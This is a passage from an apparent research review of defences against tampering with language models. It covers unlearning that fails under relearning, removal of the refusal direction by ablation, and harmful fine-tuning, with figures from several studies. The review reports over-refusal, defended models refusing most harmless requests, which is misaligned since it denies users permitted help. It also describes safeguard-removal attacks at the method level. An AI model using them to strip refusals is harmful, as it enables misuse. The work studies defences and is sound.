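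It looks like the LAT objective, except that $\delta$ now has an entry for every weight in training instead of every activation. SAM doesn't search for $\delta$ over many steps. It treats the loss as a straight slope near the current weights, in which case the worst perturbation has a formula:

$$\delta^* = \rho \, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2}$$

Putting this back into the forget loss gives approximately

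$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \lVert \nabla \ell_f(\theta) \rVert_2$$

so the model pays a penalty for sitting on a steep part of the loss. That makes intuitive sense as a defence. If the forget loss is steep, one training step in the right direction undoes a lot of unlearning, and if it is flat, one step undoes little. The method also avoids several gaps in the argument for LAT, because a weight perturbation affects every token and can reach every layer that the unlearning trains. It still has a bound, though. Fan and colleagues used $\rho = 0.01$ and found that a value ten times smaller hardly helped, while one ten times larger got in the way of the unlearning.

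They added SAM to NPO on Zephyr-7B, then attacked the resulting model by training it on documents from the forget set. The table converts their results to the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly. Each attack figure is an average over five random choices of documents.

| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 documents, once | 43 | 30 |
| 20 documents, twice | 60 | 37 |
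| 20 documents, three times | 63 | 41 |
| 40 documents, once | 61 | 50 |
| 60 documents, once | 63 | 55 |

Both models start at 26%, so this comparison avoids the problem with starting points in the LAT experiments. The benefit is a much slower recovery of the unlearned knowledge.

SAM's advantage also shrinks quickly when the attack uses more documents. Training on 20 documents three times uses as many examples as training on 60 documents once, and plain NPO ends at 63% either way. With SAM, the model reaches 41% with the repeated documents and 55% with the fresh ones. If Zephyr's original score is taken as 64%, the 60-document attack has recovered about three quarters of the loss, and 60 documents is still a tiny amount. This also casts some doubt on Sheshadri and colleagues' attack, which trains repeatedly on the same two documents. SAM looks strongest against that kind of attack, and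 LAT may benefit from it in the same way.

Both NPO models had also lost much of their general ability. Their MMLU scores were 44% without SAM and 42% with it, while RMU scored 57%, close to Zephyr's original level. SAM made RMU more resistant too, but still less resistant than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap to RMU training only layers 5, 6 and 7, while the attacker can train all layers. The same explanation would apply to RMU with LAT. The paper's main experiments don't include LAT, so they don't directly compare perturbing weights with perturbing activations.

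They compared SAM with ways of smoothing the loss that take less compute. Adding random noise to the weights did as well as SAM at 40 documents, where both models scored 50%, but fell behind at 60, with 59% against 55%. Averaging the weights during training nearly matched SAM at 20 documents but did little at 60. Like Yuan and colleagues' results with random perturbations, these results suggest that much of the protection comes from making the model less sensitive in general.

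SAM also protected against adversarial prompts. An automated search for adversarial prefixes recovered a good deal of the unlearned knowledge after plain NPO, but none after NPO with SAM. Training against weight perturbations therefore seems to help against prompts, but there is still little evidence that training against activation perturbations helps against weight changes.

### A model that never learned

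All of these methods try to make a model resemble one that never saw the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a model, or something close to it. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full data and others on data from which they had first removed documents related to hazardous biology.

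The simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list drawn from the WMDP forget set. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A gentler version passed suspicious documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier, which restored many of them. The whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology.

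O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They did this four times, twice on all the weights and twice on adapters. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, and ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their biology scores. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, 16 steps were enough to undo unlearning, which suggests how much harder it is to restore absent knowledge than hidden knowledge. The comparison is inexact because the models, attacks and questions all differ, and O'Brien and colleagues' models had less biology knowledge to begin with.

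Their work also contains the longest relearning test of LAT. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT. The LAT version perturbed activations at six layers and used four search steps per training step. They chose circuit breaking because they read Che and colleagues' benchmark as showing that it was the state of the art in resisting tampering.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without LAT, though LAT tended to help against some prompt attacks. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid both versions, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as either under adversarial fine-tuning. Models trained with circuit breaking and LAT clearly relearned the knowledge faster than models that never had it, which is evidence against the view that LAT removes knowledge, at least in this combination. Among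 the kinds of tampering, LAT stood out only against perturbed activations, the attack it trains against. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking with LAT resisted that attack better than filtering did.

This is only one way of combining LAT with one method, and a better-tuned version might do somewhat better. But it would have to close a tenfold gap, and nothing in the other experiments suggests that LAT has an effect that large.

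A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a research abstract containing the answer, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, with or without LAT, largely stopped them from using the abstract. The two kinds of defence therefore complement each other, and LAT-style training may be more useful as an addition to filtering than as a replacement for it. Every defence failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt.

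Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists. A developer who discovers a problem later can use only unlearning and refusal training.

### What a rising score measures

O'Brien and colleagues also identify a problem with the test used for nearly all these figures. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the public WMDP biology questions, so a model can score far above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any of the relevant biology.

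If unlearning disrupts everything the model does with biological text, including its ability to spot plausible answers, a little retraining could restore that ability and raise the score into the forties while most of the knowledge stayed lost. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the RMU model with LAT ended at 43%, which is lower than the score from always choosing the longest answer.

There is some evidence that WMDP scores can rise without a model learning correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by training their filtered models on false biology written by another language model, but this often raised the models' WMDP scores. The models couldn't have learned correct facts from false documents, so the researchers suspect that training on text resembling biology helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

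This can't explain the main findings. Scores of 57% to 71% in Che and colleagues' benchmark are too high for the longest-answer rule to produce, and Deeb and Roger found strong recovery on held-back facts that were chosen to be hard to guess. But it means small differences at the lower end of the scale, including the apparent advantage of RMU with LAT on biology, may have little to do with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues offer two better tests. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other doesn't show the model a list of options, and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

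### An experiment that would settle it

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* distinguishes three depths of unlearning: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, in which the model is equivalent to one trained without the data. It concludes that current benchmarks measure suppressed behaviour well but can't certify that any knowledge is gone. Placing LAT on this scale would require following the whole course of relearning and comparing it with that of a model that starts without the knowledge.

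O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models that share an architecture and most of their training data. One could unlearn biology in the unfiltered model with RMU alone, with RMU and LAT, and with RMU and SAM, using the filtered model as the control. Versions with random perturbations and with perturbed embeddings would show whether the adversary and the depth of the perturbation matter.

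Before any attack, the unlearned versions should have the same biology score and general ability. Otherwise the result will again depend on which version started lower. Each version should then undergo the same attacks for the full 10,000 steps, with several random seeds, a search over learning rates, and training data that ranges from Wikipedia to the forget set. The questions should include facts that the attacker's documents don't cover. It would also be wise to teach every model some unrelated new facts, to detect defences that work only by making the model worse at learning anything.

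Let $n(s)$ be the number of steps that the best attack needs to reach a score $s$. The advantage of having once known the material is then

$$\text{saving}(s) = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}(s)}{n_{\text{control}}(s)}$$

The saving is the fraction of the control's training steps that the unlearned model doesn't need. It is zero if the unlearned model learns as slowly as the control, which means the knowledge is gone, and close to 100% if the model recovers at once. Suppose the control needs 5,000 steps to reach 45%, plain RMU needs 10, and RMU with LAT needs 50 (made-up figures). The savings are then 99.8% for plain RMU and 99% for RMU with LAT. LAT would have made the attack five times as long, which might matter to the operator of a fine-tuning service, but it would have removed almost none of the knowledge.

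Each long attack in O'Brien et al. took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At that rate, testing six models with three seeds and four attacks each would take about 2,400 GPU hours, not counting the search over learning rates. That is a substantial project for an academic lab but a small one for a company that trains such models.

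## Does refusal survive removal of the refusal direction?

Directional ablation shifts a model's activations without further training, much as the adversary does in LAT, so LAT should be more likely to protect against it than against relearning. Three research groups have tested this and found inconsistent protection. Where the protection looked strongest, the model had usually begun to refuse harmless requests too.

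### Training against the direction itself

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method of Yu and colleagues, does without LAT's search for a damaging perturbation. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Write $H(x)$ for the activations on a request $x$, and $H(x) - R$ for the same activations without the refusal direction. The loss is

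$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H(x) - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\big]$$

For harmful requests, the target answer $y$ is a refusal, and with probability $p$ the model has to produce it with the refusal direction removed from its activations. For harmless requests, $y$ is a helpful answer, and the activations are unchanged.

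Yu and colleagues re-estimate the refusal direction every four training steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because if the direction stayed fixed, the model could learn to refuse through a different one.

### Whether jailbreaks act along this direction

Yu and colleagues hoped that training a model to withstand ablation would also protect it against jailbreaks, on the theory that jailbreaks weaken the same signal. They tested the theory with four kinds of jailbreak on three models, measuring how successful jailbreaks of each kind shifted the model's average activation on harmful requests. The shift was much closer to the reverse of the refusal direction than to a control direction, which they got by splitting the same prompts at random.

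Nearly all the previously successful jailbreaks failed when rerun with the component along the refusal direction held at its average value for the original, undisguised requests.

The second experiment is weaker than it looks because Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction. Restoring it might therefore trigger a refusal however the jailbreak worked. The measured shifts don't have this problem. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal, but they don't show that this is all jailbreaks do. Some token strings still jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama-3, often by making it respond in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the prompts they used to compute the direction were too uniform in language and style.

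They also argue that ablation is close to the worst perturbation an adversary could find, which would make LAT's search unnecessary. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and refusal directions from the last few layers did almost as much damage as the most damaging random vector. But this is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random vectors are almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. A perturbation found by gradient search would have been a fairer comparison.

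### Results on Llama-3-8B

Yu and colleagues then attacked several versions of Llama-3-8B with ablation. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version answered.

| Training | No attack | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| Refusal training | 4.9 | 50.8 |
| R2D2 | 4.8 | 43.9 |
| Embedding perturbations | 7.4 | 36.5 |
| LAT | 3.3 | 45.0 |
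| ReFAT | 7.6 | 10.4 |

The LAT model tested was the one Sheshadri and colleagues had released. LAT lowered the success of ablation by about 8 points, while perturbing only the token embeddings lowered it by about 17. There is therefore no sign here that perturbing deeper layers protects better against ablation than perturbing the embeddings alone, although the LAT model came from a different team and was trained on different data.

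A small gain is roughly what we would expect from the two-feature illustration, where an attacker who found the new direction could also still remove it.

ReFAT did far better, lowering the attack's success rate from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. But Yu and colleagues tested it with the same attack used in its training, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who removes a different direction, or several.

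### Why a low harm score can mislead

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2026) ran a broader test in *INSEP*, comparing seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence with three random seeds and tested it against five attacks. Four of these edit the defended model's weights: plain ablation deletes the refusal direction, affine editing removes it with an added offset, a third edit removes several directions at once, and an automated search tries many possible edits. The fifth attack is prefilling.

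A classifier scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1. These are the scores on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Attack | Undefended | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.734 |
| Affine editing | 0.576 | 0.109 | 0.769 |
| Several directions | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.604 |
| Automated search | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.847 |
| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.528 |

LAT helped somewhat against plain ablation, a lot against affine editing and prefilling, and not at all against the automated search. Plain ablation and affine editing use the same estimate of the direction, so the difference in how much LAT helped must come mostly from how they remove it. This may be because an edit with a fixed offset resembles the added vectors that LAT trains against, while a full deletion can be a much larger change.

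However, a harm score alone can be misleading, because a model that produces gibberish, dodges every question or refuses everything also gets a low score. On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT reduced the harm score to about 0.003, the lowest of any defence, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests and its MMLU score fell from 0.467 to 0.309.

Brugere and colleagues therefore rank the defences by a composite score:

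$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Taking the minimum prevents good grammar from offsetting evasive answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

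For LAT on Qwen2.5-7B, harm averages 0.355 over the five attacks, directness is the weakest of the three qualities at 0.833, and the model keeps 99% of its MMLU score. Its overall score is $0.645 \times 0.833 \times 0.991 \approx 0.53$, compared with $0.496 \times 0.949 \times 1 \approx 0.47$ for the undefended model. LAT loses most of its apparent lead on harm because about one response in six didn't address the question.

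Averaged over all eight models, LAT scores 0.517 and the undefended models score 0.469. But an attacker would pick whichever attack works best, and counting only that attack, the averages are 0.215 and 0.170. By this measure, LAT scores lower than the undefended model on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.114 against 0.145.

ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models and averaged 0.391, which seems inconsistent with the results of Yu and colleagues. Brugere and colleagues had no public code to use, so they rebuilt the method from the paper and trained with different data. Their version also made prefilling far more effective on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself had weakened the model's refusals. ReFAT's poor score may therefore be due more to the training data than to the method.

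### LAT's protection and its over-refusal

The effect of LAT varied widely between models. Under plain ablation, harm over the eight models averaged 0.455 without a defence and 0.436 with LAT. This small reduction comes entirely from Llama-3.2-1B, which refused nearly everything. Over the other seven, harm averaged 0.456 without LAT and 0.498 with it. LAT clearly lowered harm on three of them, made almost no difference on Mistral-7B, and raised it on Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B.

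Plain ablation hardly worked on two of the undefended models, with harm of 0.121 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.097 on Phi-4, so a comparison on those two partly depends on whether the attack happened to work. Using the most harmful of the five attacks on each model is fairer. By that measure, LAT lowers average harm across the same seven models from 0.82 to 0.69, which is a real gain, but the attacker can still get most of what they wanted.

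Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested LAT on six more models. They used released weights for Llama-3-8B and trained the other five with LAT, choosing among a few settings for each. The table shows the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered, and the success rate of ablation. Each arrow runs from the undefended model's value to the LAT model's value.

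| Model | Harmless requests answered | Ablation success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 → 0.0 | 90.7 → 0.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98.0 → 0.4 | 84.9 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.8 → 20.8 | 85.1 → 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 → 51.2 | 66.5 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0 → 63.6 | 86.3 → 4.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 96.8 → 84.4 | 87.0 → 59.2 |

Taken alone, the last column overstates LAT's success, because the Qwen3 and Yi models had stopped answering such requests altogether and could barely hold a conversation. GLM-4 stayed the most willing to help, but it was also by far the easiest to attack. LAT worked best on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which still conversed as well as before and resisted ablation almost completely. Even these two refused about a third of the harmless requests that the undefended models answered.

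The over-refusal may have weakened the attack. The attacker estimates the direction from the difference between the model's activations on requests it should refuse and on requests it should answer. If the model refuses both, those activations may look alike, and the estimate will be poor. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Over-refusal may also explain an apparent contradiction about Llama-3-8B. Muhamed and colleagues report that ablating the refusal direction succeeded on 6.8% of requests after LAT, while Yu and colleagues report 45.0%. The LAT model that Muhamed and colleagues tested answered 21% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 98% for the one Yu and colleagues tested. The MMLU scores differ too, so the two teams almost certainly tested different weights.

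The two newer studies agree that LAT and ReFAT do little or nothing to stop the automated search. On Llama-3-8B, the search succeeded 88.7% of the time without a defence, 82.3% with LAT and 85.3% with ReFAT. On Qwen2.5-7B, neither method lowered the harm.

### Hardening refusal or spoiling the estimate

ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing after one estimated refusal direction is removed. DeepRefusal (Xie and colleagues, 2025) also removes the direction at random during training. ART similarly trains refusal to persist after the direction is removed, and Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) proposed it as an addition to defences against harmful fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues point out that all three methods leave the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests clearly separate, so an attacker can still estimate a usable direction from those activations.

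Used on its own, ART lowered harm on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.801 to 0.160 under plain ablation, but only from 0.847 to 0.598 under the automated search. On Llama-3.2-1B, many of the safe answers were not refusals. Asked for help breaking into a company's network, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant but would be happy to help. Of 500 harmful requests, 163 got a non-answer like this. When the researchers pressed the model with a follow-up message, it repeated itself word for word in 159 of those cases, and it never gave a harmful answer.

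Another group of methods tries to spoil the estimate instead. INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose themselves, trains the model until harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction. For each request, let $s$ be the component of the activation along that direction. Separability at a layer is

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean } s \text{ on harmful} - \text{mean } s \text{ on harmless})^2}{\text{variance of } s \text{ on harmful} + \text{variance of } s \text{ on harmless}}$$

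Because $d$ is a ratio, the model can't lower it just by shrinking its activations. At each step, the program selects the harmful and harmless requests that are still easiest to tell apart, estimates the direction from them, and adjusts the weights to reduce $d$.

Lowering $d$ alone could destroy refusal, since a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can't refuse only the harmful ones. Three further terms prevent this by training the model to reproduce its original refusals, to reproduce its original helpful answers, and to refuse even when its response already has a compliant opening written for it.

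In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, the gap between the two averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09 while the spread within each group rose from 0.39 to 1.33, so $d$ fell from about 15 to less than 0.01. The model still held the distinction, because a linear classifier that could use any direction separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly. When Brugere and colleagues removed the classifier's direction instead, the defended model still refused, with harm of 0.036. They think this direction tracks what a request is about, because it separates the two groups even at the first layer of the untrained model, before any decision to refuse.

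Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the signal. For a matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream, a unit refusal direction $r$ and a random vector $a$ (the alias), the simplest version of the edit is

$$W' = W + (a - r)\,r^{\mathsf{T}} W$$

If $W$ would have written an amount $c$ along $r$, the edited matrix writes $c\,a$ instead. The term $-\,r\,r^{\mathsf{T}}W$ is the same edit an attacker makes to remove refusal, but here the information is kept along $a$. Truong then corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream so that they respond roughly as before. The method needs no fine-tuning. However, $c\,a$ still differs between harmful and harmless requests, so an attacker who compares average activations on the edited model may find the alias $a$.

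Muhamed and colleagues add a decoy direction $u$, perpendicular to refusal. They repurpose a few of the least important neurons in the MLP layers so that each one reads the refusal component $c$ and writes a large signal along $u$. When $c$ is large and positive, the signal grows roughly with $c^2$, so harmful requests produce a far larger signal than harmless ones. The attacker's difference of averages then points mostly along the decoy. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the success rate of plain ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the model still answered 91.6% of harmless requests. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

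They also prove a limit on how closely the attacker's estimate can line up with refusal. For an attacker who removes one direction,

$$\text{overlap} \;\le\; \frac{\text{refusal signal}}{\text{decoy strength} - \text{everything else}}$$

where "everything else" is the size of the contrast that doesn't come from the decoy, and an overlap of 1 means the attacker has found a refusal direction exactly. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by 3 units along refusal and 30 along the decoy. The bound is then $3/(30-3) \approx 0.11$, and the actual overlap is about 0.10.

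This bound can't be the whole explanation, because ablation can remove all of the refusal signal even when the overlap is small. If the harmless average is set to zero, the harmful average has a length of about 30.1 along the estimated direction. Ablating that direction removes $30.1 \times 0.10 \approx 3$ units of refusal, which is all of it. Ablating the direction of the difference between two averages always makes the averages equal. The measured protection must also depend on something else, such as how the decoy varies between requests or how later layers rebuild the refusal signal.

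### What INSEP's first place is worth

INSEP ranked first on its developers' benchmark, which uses a score they designed. The table gives the average composite score across the models, using either the mean harm of the five attacks or the harm of the worst attack. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The alias method has results for only seven models.

| Defence | Average attack | Worst attack |
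|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Aliases | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP's lead is large, and leaving out prefilling, which INSEP trains against directly, barely changes it. But Brugere and colleagues also tested INSEP with parts removed, and the results make its lead harder to interpret. In that experiment, the full method scored 0.878 on Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.692 without the separability term and with training requests picked at random. This reduced version is essentially careful refusal training on the model's own answers, with some practice against prefilling, but it still beats every rival in the benchmark on this model, including ART at 0.607 and LAT at 0.517. More than half of INSEP's improvement over the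 undefended model therefore comes from ordinary training rather than its central idea.

The same applies to the comparison with LAT. If a good set of training answers makes that much difference, a benchmark in which each defence is trained on its own data can't isolate the effect of perturbing activations.

LAT's settings were probably poor as well. Most of the defences ran at their published defaults. LAT's defaults were a perturbation bound of 6 at the token embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, which Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen for models with 32 layers. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so some of these layers don't exist in either model, and Brugere and colleagues list no replacements. They chose the batch size of 2 themselves. LAT is sensitive to its settings, so these choices may partly explain the model that refused almost everything.

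Tuning made a big difference to the other methods. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best configurations raised representation rerouting from 0.459 to 0.763, the alias method from 0.416 to 0.743 and ART from 0.607 to 0.730. They left out LAT and Booster because of training problems. None of the tuned rivals reached INSEP's default score of 0.864, so tuned LAT might not have either. Still, LAT's rank in the table is not a reliable measure of what it can do.

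The tuning search optimized performance against only two of the attacks, affine editing and prefilling. The best version of representation rerouting did very well against both, but it scored 0.824 for harm under plain ablation, slightly worse than no defence.

### When the attacker estimates again

A fair test lets the attacker re-estimate the refusal direction on the defended model. Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 quick edits besides their decoys, and several failed this test. For example, after they rotated the refusal direction, ablation succeeded on 68% of requests once the attacker re-estimated the direction.

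Truong scored how strongly each model leans towards refusal, with higher scores meaning more refusal, and re-estimated the refusal direction after each defence. Ablation lowered the undefended Llama-3-8B's score from 10.0 to 5.7, and that of the version with aliases from 10.2 to 7.8. The undefended model still leaned towards refusal after the attack, so this is not a severe test. Ablation worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, lowering the undefended model's score from 7.1 to −16.0 and that of the version with aliases from 7.2 to −1.3. The aliases clearly helped there, but the attack still partly succeeded. The aliases also reduced Gemma's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%.

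INSEP held up well when the attacker used new prompts. Most attacks in the benchmark drew their prompts from the same collections as INSEP's training data, which could have made it look more robust than it is. With prompts from a collection absent from that data, plain ablation produced harm of 0.033 on Llama-3.2-1B with INSEP, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

INSEP was less secure against an attacker who could use other token positions in the prompt. It normally trains on the activation at the final token of the request. When the attacker could choose among the last five tokens, the worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. For half of the models, the most effective attack on INSEP was removing several directions at once, which might be expected because INSEP trains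 against a single direction per layer.

Muhamed and colleagues simulated a more persistent attacker who removes a direction, estimates a new one on the resulting model, removes that too, and continues for up to eight rounds. On Llama-3-8B, at the worst point for each defence, this attack succeeded 60% of the time against ReFAT, 65% against a version of the decoys built to resist several directions, 75% against circuit breaking, and 58% against RepBend, another method that reshapes a model's representations. Ablating a single direction had succeeded less than 5% of the time against each of ReFAT, circuit breaking and RepBend. Building the decoys to resist several directions makes them weaker against a single one. In a separate comparison, ablating one direction succeeded 10% of the time with one group of decoy neurons and 27% with four.

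The repeated attacks also made the models worse at conversation. The decoy model's score fell from about 7.4 out of 10 before the attack to 5.8 after eight rounds. The ReFAT model's score fell as low as 2.5 in the first round and was 4.0 after the eighth. A 60% success rate is less useful to an attacker if the model can barely write, and some of ReFAT's resistance may just reflect damage to the model.

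INSEP has not been tested on the same eight rounds, and the decoy method came out too late for Brugere and colleagues to include it, so the two have not been directly compared. Brugere and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who uses gradients to search for the best direction to remove from the defended model. They claim only that INSEP makes attacks that depend on an estimate harder.

All of this assumes that the attacker has only the defended weights. Truong therefore warns developers to apply the alias method before they first release a model, and the decoy method depends on the same condition.

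## Does refusal survive harmful fine-tuning?

Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test their refusal models against harmful fine-tuning. Only two later studies appear to have tested LAT this way, and neither found that it kept a model refusing.

Results on directional ablation can't fill this gap. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and leave it out of their benchmark, so LAT's score there doesn't measure resistance to it. Results for ART show that resistance to ablation may have little to do with resistance to harmful fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that applying ART to Llama-3.1-8B reduced ablation's success rate on harmful requests from 99% to 65%. The success rate of harmful fine-tuning barely changed, going from 76.6% to 76.8%.

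### Nine versions of Llama 3

Che and colleagues followed their unlearning benchmark with a smaller experiment on refusal, using nine publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was the original model, and another was an "uncensored" version trained to answer everything. The other seven had various kinds of extra refusal training. They included a LAT model from Sheshadri and colleagues, the same group's control model with refusal training but no LAT, a representation rerouting model and a TAR model.

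The attacks were much the same as in the unlearning benchmark. The harmful fine-tuning was very light, with 16 or 64 examples and 2 to 16 training steps. Che and colleagues took these examples from a part of Sheshadri and colleagues' dataset that had not been used for training. If anything, this should have favoured the LAT model, which had been trained to make such answers improbable.

Attacks could still jailbreak every safety-trained model. The most damaging were fine-tuning and Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn prompt attack by Haize Labs. Che and colleagues considered LAT and representation rerouting the state of the art among open models that resist jailbreaks, so the failures weren't limited to weak defences.

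Fine-tuning matched or beat the best single-turn prompt attack on eight of the nine models. The exception was the uncensored model, which had little refusal left to remove. A model that resists prompt attacks well may therefore still be vulnerable to even a few steps of fine-tuning.

Whether it makes a model somewhat harder to fine-tune is less clear. Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the success of tampering and the success of single-turn prompts, but they tested only nine models, which is too few to rule one out. The success of tampering did correlate with the success of Cascade.

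Che and colleagues also looked at which attacks tend to succeed on the same models. Three underlying factors explained 96% of the variation, and in the largest factor the success of all the attacks rose or fell together. This is weak evidence that some models are more robust than others to every attack, because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways, so three factors will often explain a great deal. The uncensored model could also produce much of the pattern by itself. The study measured how much each attack increased compliance, and compliance can't increase much in a model that already complies.

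### A more determined attacker

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 models against nine tampering attacks, trying 40 configurations of every attack on every model. They kept the configuration that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. The limit on the score drop prevents an attack that wrecks the model from counting as a success.

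The models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each defended with a different method: LAT, ReFAT, representation rerouting, TAR, or CRL, which extends representation rerouting with contrastive learning. Each method's developers released the weights. An automatic grader scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

All 21 models, including the LAT model, scored above 0.74 under their worst attack. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 under its worst attack and averaged 0.85 over the malicious ones. Hossain and colleagues credit only CRL and TAR with partial improvements, but CRL scored almost the same as the undefended model under malicious attacks, at 0.87 for the worst attack and 0.85 on average.

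TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model failed to give the letter of an option as instructed. Accepting answers in other forms raised its score only to 0.24, so most of the loss was not due to answer format.

How much TAR helps also depends on the grader. A second grader gave it an average score of 0.41 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of this large reduction may come from the damage to the model.

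ReFAT failed even though it had resisted ablation of a single direction well in two earlier studies. Its result, like ART's, suggests that a model can learn to refuse without relying on a single direction and still be easy to retrain.

The results also help explain why training against perturbations might not be enough. Averaged over all the models, the different kinds of harmful fine-tuning scored between 0.76 and 0.84. An attack that perturbs the model's internal representations, similar to what LAT trains against, was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

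A larger model did no better in a preliminary test without defences. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83, where higher is worse.

### Why a firm refusal can be easy to train away

A simple calculation suggests one reason why LAT might not help much. It is an illustration rather than a published result.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and let $p$ be the probability that it complies. Write $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is a score that training can raise or lower. With only two possible answers, both the "toward" and "away" terms of LAT's loss become $-\log(1-p)$. The attacker minimizes $-\log p$ instead. The slopes of the two losses are

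$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = p, \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log p\big] = -(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.01$, the slope has magnitude 0.01 for the defender and 0.99 for the attacker. The attacker's training signal is therefore strongest where the defender's has faded, and LAT's perturbations only delay that fading.

Suppose each of the attacker's steps raises $z$ by half the size of the slope. Starting from $p = 0.01$, the attacker needs about 11 steps to make the model comply half the time. If LAT had made compliance a hundred times less likely, lowering $p$ to 0.0001, the attacker would need about 20 steps, only nine more.

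A better defence might change how far $z$ moves at each step. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning optimise for this directly, whereas LAT could do it only by chance.

### Vaccine and Booster

Huang, Hu and Liu published Vaccine in 2024. It resembles LAT, but they designed it with fine-tuning in mind. They had observed that training on harmful data shifts a model's hidden embeddings (its activations) even on the requests it had learned to refuse. Vaccine therefore teaches the model to keep refusing while those embeddings shift. For a request $x$ and a refusal $y$, its objective is

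$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_L) \rVert \le \rho} \; -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta_1, \dots, \delta_L)$$

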